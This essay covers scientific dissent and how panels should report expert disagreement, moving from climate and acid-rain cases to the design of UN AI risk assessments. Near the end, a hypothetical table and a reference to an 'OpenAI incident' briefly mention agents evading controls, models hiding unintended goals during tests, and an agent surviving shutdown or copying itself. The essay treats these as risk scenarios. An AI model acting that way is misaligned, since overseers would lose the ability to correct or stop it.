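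Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, recommends that groups without a consensus publish a minority report beside the majority's. Members who expect a published dissent have a reason to check their own argument more carefully, and readers learn which evidence was in dispute. The US National Institutes of Health allowed such reports on its medical consensus panels from 1977 to 2013, but the panels produced only three minority reports, compared with more than 160 panel reports. This may be because members nearly always agreed or because dissenters nearly always gave way. One drawback of publishing dissent is that even modest disagreement among scientists weakens public support for environmental policy, according to evidence Dang cites.

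### Can anyone identify harmful dissent?

Philosophers mostly agree that dissent helps science by exposing weak arguments, but Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that some dissent hinders it. They say scientists waste time answering the same bad objections, and may avoid a subject or understate their findings for fear of attack. In 2005, after two critics disputed a reconstruction of past temperatures by the climate scientist Michael Mann, Congressman Joe Barton demanded details of Mann's funding, data and computer code. Mann called answering him a "major time sink". Biddle and Leuschner rely heavily on Mann's own book for this episode.

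They do not object to dissenters for having a financial motive or hoping for a particular result, because good scientists often have both. Their account instead depends on "inductive risk", the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. They consider dissent from a claim harmful if it meets four conditions together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
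2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. The research protects producers from the cost of a mistake at the public's expense.
4. Producers and the public are largely different people, so one group bears the risk of a false alarm and the other the risk of a missed danger.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, illustrates the second and third conditions. About 90 per cent of government-funded studies linked low doses to harm, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Using that strain reduced the chance of a false alarm but raised the chance of missing a real danger, and it broke one of toxicologists' written standards.

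Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that anyone can reliably identify harmful dissent this way. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, sets out their objections. The third condition misses two of the clearest cases, because people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or dispute the safety of childhood vaccines are arguing against the interests of drug companies. The second condition is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about whether anyone broke the rules, as when one side discards data as noise that the other considers meaningful.

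Biddle and Leuschner never said that all harmful dissent meets their conditions, so the first objection does not refute them, but it does make the conditions less useful. De Melo-Martín and Intemann add in *The Fight Against Doubt* that the usual ways of combating bad dissent are ineffective and could make matters worse. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls targeting such dissent "both misguided and dangerous".

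Miller tries to rescue the idea by counting dissent as inappropriate if it came from a politically illegitimate process, spread the risks of error unjustly, or used a standard of evidence that could not produce a meaningful answer. A company researcher's work on a genetically modified maize illustrates the third condition. In one experiment, almost all the ladybirds that ate the maize had died after eight days. In the next, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the maize safe. A panel could catch that by reading the methods, but Miller's other two conditions require political judgements, and experts may disagree about those as much as they do about the science. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* proposes two simpler conditions, that the research is skewed and that someone spreads it effectively to the public.

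None of the three dissenters in the table clearly meets all of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. Patterson wanted to protect the public, Singer was judging existing evidence rather than doing new research, and Krug published his argument in *Science*. The conditions also don't cover Robert Kehoe, because his defence of leaded petrol was the accepted view for about forty years. It probably did more damage than any dissent in these histories.

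According to Miller's survey of the field, John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that a group can criticise its own ideas effectively only if some members really believe the opposing view. The members need not all accept the conclusion, but they should agree that the discussion was adequate. A visible minority can make this agreement more credible, because outsiders can ask the dissenters whether they got a fair hearing. Singer's signed appendix could have served this purpose, but his letter to a congressman made the disagreement look deeper than it was.

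### The 2025 climate working group

In March 2025 the US Department of Energy set up a panel entirely of dissenters. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked its five scientists. Around the same time, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment.

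The department said it wanted "clarity and balance" about climate science. The group sent its report to the EPA in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The EPA was preparing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which is the basis for federal limits on them. In July the department published the report, which questioned how severe global warming would be.

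Critics of mainstream climate science can be well qualified. Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, counted about ten prominent American critics, including Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric scientist at MIT and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. She stressed that they were not necessarily wrong, but she objected to the well-funded campaigns that gave a few people's unreviewed opinions so much influence.

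The working group's main weakness was that all its members were critics. Someone who thought earlier assessments had ignored critics could defend inviting them, but inviting no one else repeated the mistake of the 1972 lead review, which left Patterson out. Both panels lacked the person most likely to find the flaw in their argument.

The objections therefore came from outside. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote “Climate Science Report” is Not Exempt* describes a rebuttal by more than 85 scientists. It also cites a September 2025 National Academies report that found the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute and had grown stronger since 2009. The fund opposes the working group and had joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in suing the government on 12 August.

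The lawsuit concerned the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires advisory panels to hold open meetings, keep open records and have a fair balance of members. Wright disbanded the group in September (Michigan Public, *Trump's Energy Department disbands group that sowed doubt about climate change*, 2025). The government argued that the members had only exchanged facts and information, which would have exempted them from the law. Judge William Young rejected that argument on 17 September (Bloomberg Law, *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules*, 2025).

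In December the government stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law, and Young ordered it to hand over the group's records (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). He later made it name the federal employees who had reviewed the report. In his final judgment, on 30 January 2026, Young declared that the law had applied to the group, accepted the release of the records as a sufficient remedy, and dismissed the EPA from the case (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*). He found that the violations, including the lack of fair balance, were "established as a matter of law" (quoted in Energy Central, *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco*).

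The group no longer exists, but its report remains on the public record. Young ruled on how the department had assembled and run the panel, and left the report's scientific claims to scientists.

### Four tests for a dissenting claim

A panel can avoid guessing at a dissenter's motives by testing the claim. Krug's argument about the Adirondacks is a useful example because it was neither foolish nor correct:

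| Test | Question for the dissenter | Krug's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How would this work? | Passes: as logged forests grew back, the soil became more acidic, and so did the lakes |
| A prediction that could fail | What result would count against it? | Passes: the lakes should have become more acidic when land use changed |
| Disclosed funding | Who paid, and could they control the results? | Passes: he worked on a public research programme |
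| The strongest contrary evidence | How do you explain it? | Fails for the Adirondacks: algae in the mud showed that most of the more acidic lakes had acidified further in the twentieth century, in step with acid rain |

Krug's claim was worth investigating in 1983 because it passed the first two tests. It failed the last one only after researchers had examined the lake mud. His argument sounded plausible but was wrong about the Adirondacks. Even so, a panel that dismissed him as a crank would have overlooked the lakes, many of them in Florida, that were acidic for reasons other than acid rain.

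Funding should prompt questions but not decide the answer, as the British coal and electricity boards' study of acid lakes showed. The last test is the most open to dispute. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, argue that willingness to take up criticism fails to identify acceptable dissent. Each side can always say that the other has not really answered. A panel can narrow that argument by naming the observation it wants explained and publishing the dissenter's explanation.

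Panels also need to test the majority's claims. Kehoe could describe how the body excretes lead, but in 1925 no quick result could have proved him wrong. Warnings about slow dangers are also hard to test quickly. Nothing could have proved Mercer's forecast wrong for a very long time, but it implied that glaciers speed up when an ice shelf in front of them breaks apart, which scientists could check much sooner.

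### Where AI experts have no settled majority

These tests are harder to use on AI because it is often unclear who the dissenter is. When one group of well-informed people puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent, each dissents from the other. A panel that required only one side to answer the contrary evidence would prejudge the dispute.

Both sides can state a mechanism, but they offer fewer useful predictions. Forecasters spent two months looking for questions that might settle their dispute and found none that would have brought their views much closer. The two sides also start from different comparisons, so they disagree about which contrary evidence is strongest.

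Disclosing who pays an expert is still worthwhile, but it doesn't show the direction of any bias. An employee of an AI company might understate a danger to protect sales, or exaggerate it to make the product sound powerful. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions are also hard to apply here, because they depend on established standards that a dissenter could break, and there are none for estimating the chance of human extinction.

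The tests work better on narrower claims. Someone who denies that AI models can tell when researchers are testing them is disputing published measurements. A panel can ask that person for another explanation of the results and an experiment that would distinguish between the two explanations.

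## Designing AI risk assessments when experts disagree

An AI assessment panel may have to include people who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and people who put it at 20 per cent. The choices its organisers make before anyone starts writing largely determine how much readers learn from its report.

### The question and the members

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the UN panel on AI a broad remit, covering the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the trade-off in setting a panel's scope. A panel that studies only the most advanced AI may lose the support of countries that worry more about missing AI's benefits. A broader panel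 takes longer and gives governments more to argue about. When an interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, Ireland's representative published a short dissent calling the report's general tone "excessively negative".

A narrow question can also lead a panel to miss the most important harm. America's acid rain programme studied the places where acid rain lands and largely missed the damage to people's lungs. But a question as broad as "How dangerous is AI?" mixes claims that experts accept with claims they dispute. Readers would learn more if the panel took one harm at a time and answered the five questions about it separately.

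The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* argues for using the same method every year, because otherwise governments can't tell whether their policies have reduced the risk. This is hard with AI because models improve until nearly all of them get full marks on a test, which then no longer shows which ones are more capable. The panel could report results from both the old test and its replacement for a year, so that readers can connect the two records.

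Whoever appoints a panel can leave out the people most likely to disagree, as the organisers of the 1972 lead review and the 2025 climate working group did. For the UN panel, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer. The Trump administration still complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them, the Inquirer reported.

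The resolution requires a balance of regions and of men and women, but not of opinions about risk, so 40 people from all over the world could still hold the same view. But if organisers reserved seats for people with very high or very low estimates of risk, candidates might exaggerate to win a place. It would be safer for someone outside the panel to check whether any well-supported position lacks a member to defend it.

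### Company experts and company data

Organisers of an AI risk assessment can exclude people who work for AI companies, admit them if they declare their interests, or hear from them separately. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a submission from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, combined these options. Its main committee would have excluded anyone with current ties to industry or government. Companies would have had a separate advisory council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties.

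The General Assembly settled for disclosure. Nominees must declare their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep these up to date. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations.

The IPCC once let business groups speak while governments were approving its text. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a paper on the design of a new panel on drug-resistant infections, reports that this changed after a session in 1995 at which an American industry group appeared to be working with Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates to slow the meeting.

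The ozone treaty's technology panel had a better experience with engineers from companies that bought CFCs, because these engineers could test the substitutes and needed them to work. The closest equivalent for AI would be experts from hospitals, banks and electricity grids, which use AI models and would suffer if the models failed. Morse and colleagues wanted their industry council to include companies that use AI as well as developers. The developers' employees know more about the models but also have more to gain or lose from an AI panel's conclusions.

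A panel without company staff would still depend on companies, because they hold much of the evidence. The 2024 interim report relied on published sources and had no way to take in confidential data. Pouget and colleagues suggested that a trusted intermediary, such as a government AI safety institute, could collect the data, remove commercial secrets and pass on the rest. The UN resolution contains no such arrangement.

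An intermediary that saw only companies' summaries could miss errors like those in the official reports on CFC-11, which looked correct until scientists measured the air, so it would need the raw results and permission to run some tests itself. Outsiders still couldn't check findings that relied on secret data, so the panel should label those findings and say who has seen the evidence.

### What line-by-line approval involves

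Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but not the long reports behind them. *Inside the IPCC*, by O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, describes the process, drawing on five years of attending meetings and interviewing participants. About 50 authors draft a summary, and governments comment on it twice before a meeting that usually lasts five days. Staff project the text on a screen, where each sentence is yellow while delegates argue about it and green once they all accept it. Delegates can propose new wording, but it has to match the authors' understanding of the underlying report. Smaller groups meet separately to try to rewrite the most disputed sentences.

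The main benefit of having governments approve the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is that they then find it hard to dispute them. Officials also learn the science by reviewing the drafts, which matters most in countries that can't afford large assessments of their own. Governments now use IPCC reports when they review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement every five years.

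The process is slow, and some of the content is lost. One author told O'Reilly and colleagues that "at 4 am you just say yes". In 2022 the session on ways to cut emissions finished more than 40 hours late. A year later another session ran 49 hours over, and many delegates from developing countries had left before the end. Hughes and colleagues report that roughly 120 of the 195 member governments attend the IPCC's meetings, but only about 40 take an active part.

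Governments at the 2022 session also disagreed over a figure that compared spending on emission cuts with the amount needed, with countries grouped as developed or developing. The United States objected to those labels and China refused to give them up, so the chair moved the figure out of the summary. Authors expect such disputes and sometimes drop a statement beforehand because governments disliked it in review. Readers cannot tell from the final summary that the statement was dropped.

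IPCC rules let a government have its disagreement recorded, but participants regard this as a threat because it would show that consensus had failed. In 2022 China objected to a passage about the risks of temporarily exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Delegates considered recording its disagreement in a footnote, but instead added caveats that do not reveal the dispute.

Line-by-line approval would probably work badly for AI. A country whose companies build the most capable models could block any sentence that might hurt those companies, and the chance of losing control of AI is even easier to bargain over than the effects of 1.5°C of warming.

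Governments can also have a smaller role. The UN's committee on atomic radiation lets them supply data and review drafts, but not approve the text. Velasco and colleagues credit it with keeping its scientific authority for nearly seventy years while leaving safety standards to other bodies. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI, because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions. Some people whom Hughes and colleagues consulted thought governments need only approve a report's outline and review its drafts, which would let the authors decide the final text.

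Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 governments that could change the text by a two-thirds vote. Any member could also add a dissenting footnote. The proposal would have prevented any single government from blocking a sentence, but it would also have let 27 governments rewrite a scientific finding.

### How often to report, and with how many panels

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports every year, far more often than the IPCC, and its next report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Morse and colleagues wanted each working group to publish an update every six months as well.

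The Montreal Protocol required governments to reassess the evidence on ozone at least every four years, and this fixed schedule helped. Even a yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly, but more frequent reports leave reviewers less time to catch mistakes. A panel could put its slower-changing findings in the yearly report and use short updates between reports for measurements of what models can do.

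Organisers must also decide whether the same people should assess a hazard and its remedies. The ozone treaty gave these jobs to separate panels, so an argument about the price of a solvent did not cast doubt on the chemistry. The IPCC has separate working groups for climate science, for impacts and for cutting emissions, and O’Reilly and colleagues found that its reports became harder to approve as they covered solutions in more depth. The UN's AI panel can create working groups as needed, but it combines their work in one report.

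Assessing dangers and safeguards separately would be harder for AI because the same researchers often study both. Someone who has spent years on a method of controlling AI may overrate both the danger and the method, which is a reason to have other people judge the method. But if two panels worked apart, one could end up assessing safeguards for models that the other already considers out of date, so they would need to exchange drafts and work from the same list of dangers.

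### What the UN adopted

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists outside the UN would write a yearly report on the most advanced AI. The Oxford submission came in April 2025, while governments were negotiating the resolution.

| Proposal | Source | Outcome |
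|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent report on the most advanced AI | Pouget and colleagues | Adopted in effect, because the International AI Safety Report continued |
| UN report written with close government involvement | Pouget and colleagues | Not adopted |
| Council of 40 governments to approve the UN report | Morse and colleagues | Not adopted; the panel's 40 members are experts serving in a personal capacity |
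| No experts with current industry or government ties on the main committee | Morse and colleagues | Not adopted; members declare their interests |
| Four working groups fixed in advance | Morse and colleagues | Not adopted; the panel sets up its own |
| Extra reports on urgent topics | Morse and colleagues | Adopted as thematic briefs |
| Dissenting footnotes, and a norm of including all credible positions | Morse and colleagues | Absent from the resolution |

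The UN chose roughly what Pouget and colleagues had advised against, a purely scientific panel inside the UN. They had warned that such a panel might pay too little attention to the risks of advanced AI and still not win the political support that comes from involving governments. But they accepted that if the world could have only one process, a scientific report led by the UN was probably the most workable.

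Hughes and colleagues published their paper two months after the resolution, so it could not have influenced the AI panel. Their main advice was that the people who have to act on an assessment should help produce it. The General Assembly is much less involved than that, since it only hears from the AI panel's chairs up to twice a year. The Assembly could increase its involvement when it reviews the arrangement during its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

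### The IPCC's words for uncertainty

The IPCC uses two scales, likelihood and confidence, to tell readers how sure it is. In its 2007 assessment, one working group mainly used likelihood while another mixed the two, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all the groups the same rules.

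Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The level is not a probability, so a panel could have very high confidence that something has a 1 per cent chance of happening.

Likelihood does refer to probability:

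| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should normally give a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence. Where the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say so and give no confidence level.

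With these scales, hundreds of authors can use the same words for the same odds. But the categories are broad, and people tend to read a word differently when the outcome is worse. The lowest category covers both a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance, and that difference matters a great deal for a catastrophe. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers where authors have enough information, and encourage authors to describe unlikely but severe outcomes. They also warn that groups drift towards a shared view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion.

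### One disagreement, written three ways

In an invented example, 20 experts each estimate the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe by 2050. Twelve say 2 per cent, five say 20 per cent and three say 0.1 per cent. The median is 2 per cent, and the mean is (12 × 2 + 5 × 20 + 3 × 0.1) ÷ 20 = 6.2 per cent.

The median would still be 2 per cent if the five most worried members raised their estimates to 90 per cent. Those five account for about four-fifths of the mean, which matches no panel member's estimate. The choice between the mean and the median could decide a policy. A rule that cost $250 billion and halved the chance of a $10 trillion disaster would be worth the money if that chance were above 5 per cent. An official who relied on the mean would adopt the rule, and one who relied on the median would reject it.

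The panel could report its finding as a consensus sentence:

> The panel agrees that a loss-of-control catastrophe by 2050 is unlikely, but cannot rule it out.

All 20 members could honestly sign this sentence, because "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale covers any probability up to 33 per cent. But readers would not learn from it that the highest estimate is 200 times the lowest, or that a quarter of the panel thinks the chance is one in five.

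A range with a confidence label is more open:

> Members' estimates of the chance run from 0.1 to 20 per cent, with a median of 2 per cent (low confidence).

Readers can now see the gap, but not how many members are at each end or why they disagree. They might assume the estimates are spread evenly across the range, although nobody chose a number between 2 and 20. "Low confidence" could mean that there is little evidence or that members interpret the same evidence differently. Under the IPCC's guidance, a panel in this position should replace the label with "limited evidence, low agreement".

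The third version sets out each position separately:

| Members | Estimate | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | Agents sometimes evade controls, but people would probably notice and stop a serious failure | Up: an agent keeps running for weeks after its developer tries to shut it down |
| 5 | 20% | Training can produce goals that nobody intended, and models may hide them during tests | Down: auditors plant hidden goals in models, and developers' tests find nearly all of them |
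| 3 | 0.1% | A catastrophe would take many failures in a row, and people could interrupt any of them | Up: an agent obtains money and computing power and copies itself without human help |

This version is the most informative, but the numbers in the first column are easy to misread. They depend on whom the organisers appointed, so support from 12 of the 20 members doesn't mean a position has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The table also doesn't show whether the five worried members reached their view independently or learned it from the same teacher. Because the table is long, a minister's staff may cut it down to the consensus sentence.

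### Agreeing in advance what would change minds

The last column is useful only if members fill it in before they know what will happen. Each member could first write down their estimates and reasons independently, as the IPCC's guidance suggests. The members would then agree on a list of observations, decide who would verify each one, and say how far it would move their own estimates. The panel would publish the positions in its yearly report, along with a signed minority statement from any group that wanted one and a reply from the other members. When something on the list happened, the panel would publish a short update with everyone's new estimates.

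Suppose the 12 members had said they would raise their estimate from 2 to 8 per cent if an agent survived a shutdown for weeks. If an agent then did so, readers would expect the median to rise to 8 per cent. Members who stayed at 2 per cent would have to explain why they had changed their minds about the evidence.

People who disagree about the danger can agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Huawei. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and clear red lines for abilities that could undermine human control. The contributors did not have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe, or on policy, which the report leaves out. However, they had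 all chosen to contribute to a report on AI safety, so probably few of them thought the danger negligible.

The September brief on the OpenAI incident from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows that a short update can separate what happened from what might happen with more capable agents. The brief neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated uncertainty about one as a sign that AI would stay controllable. Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. But the panel had not published its members' estimates beforehand, so readers couldn't tell whether the incident had changed the members' views.

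Agreeing on evidence in advance would not bring the groups close together, as the forecasters' two-month debate showed. Any list will also omit some important events, and a company might not reveal a listed incident. The method would therefore work much better alongside a legal duty to report incidents.

### Would printed disagreement cause delay?

Opponents of a rule would certainly quote the three members who put the chance at 0.1 per cent. As Dang acknowledges, visible disagreement can weaken public support.

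If a report leaves out a disagreement, panel members can still take it to legislators, as Fred Singer did. Without a count, readers can't tell whether a dissenter speaks for half the panel or only for himself. If the hypothetical panel publishes its members' estimates, an official can answer a claim that the experts are hopelessly divided by pointing out that 17 of the 20 put the chance at 2 per cent or more.

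Agreement among those 17 members is also enough to settle some decisions. A minister could adopt a rule that is worth its cost whenever the chance is above 0.4 per cent, without choosing between the estimates of 2 and 20 per cent. A duty to report incidents needs even less agreement.

Ireland's dissent in 2024 did not stop governments from supporting the International AI Safety Report, and 29 countries nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. But Ireland objected only to the tone, so its example is little evidence of how a government opposed to regulation would use a dissent about human extinction.

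Publishing the disagreement would probably delay the $250 billion rule, which is worth its cost only if the chance is above 5 per cent. Fifteen of the 20 members put it lower. A government that hesitated would be responding to a real dispute about that chance, which a consensus sentence would have hidden from the people who had to decide.
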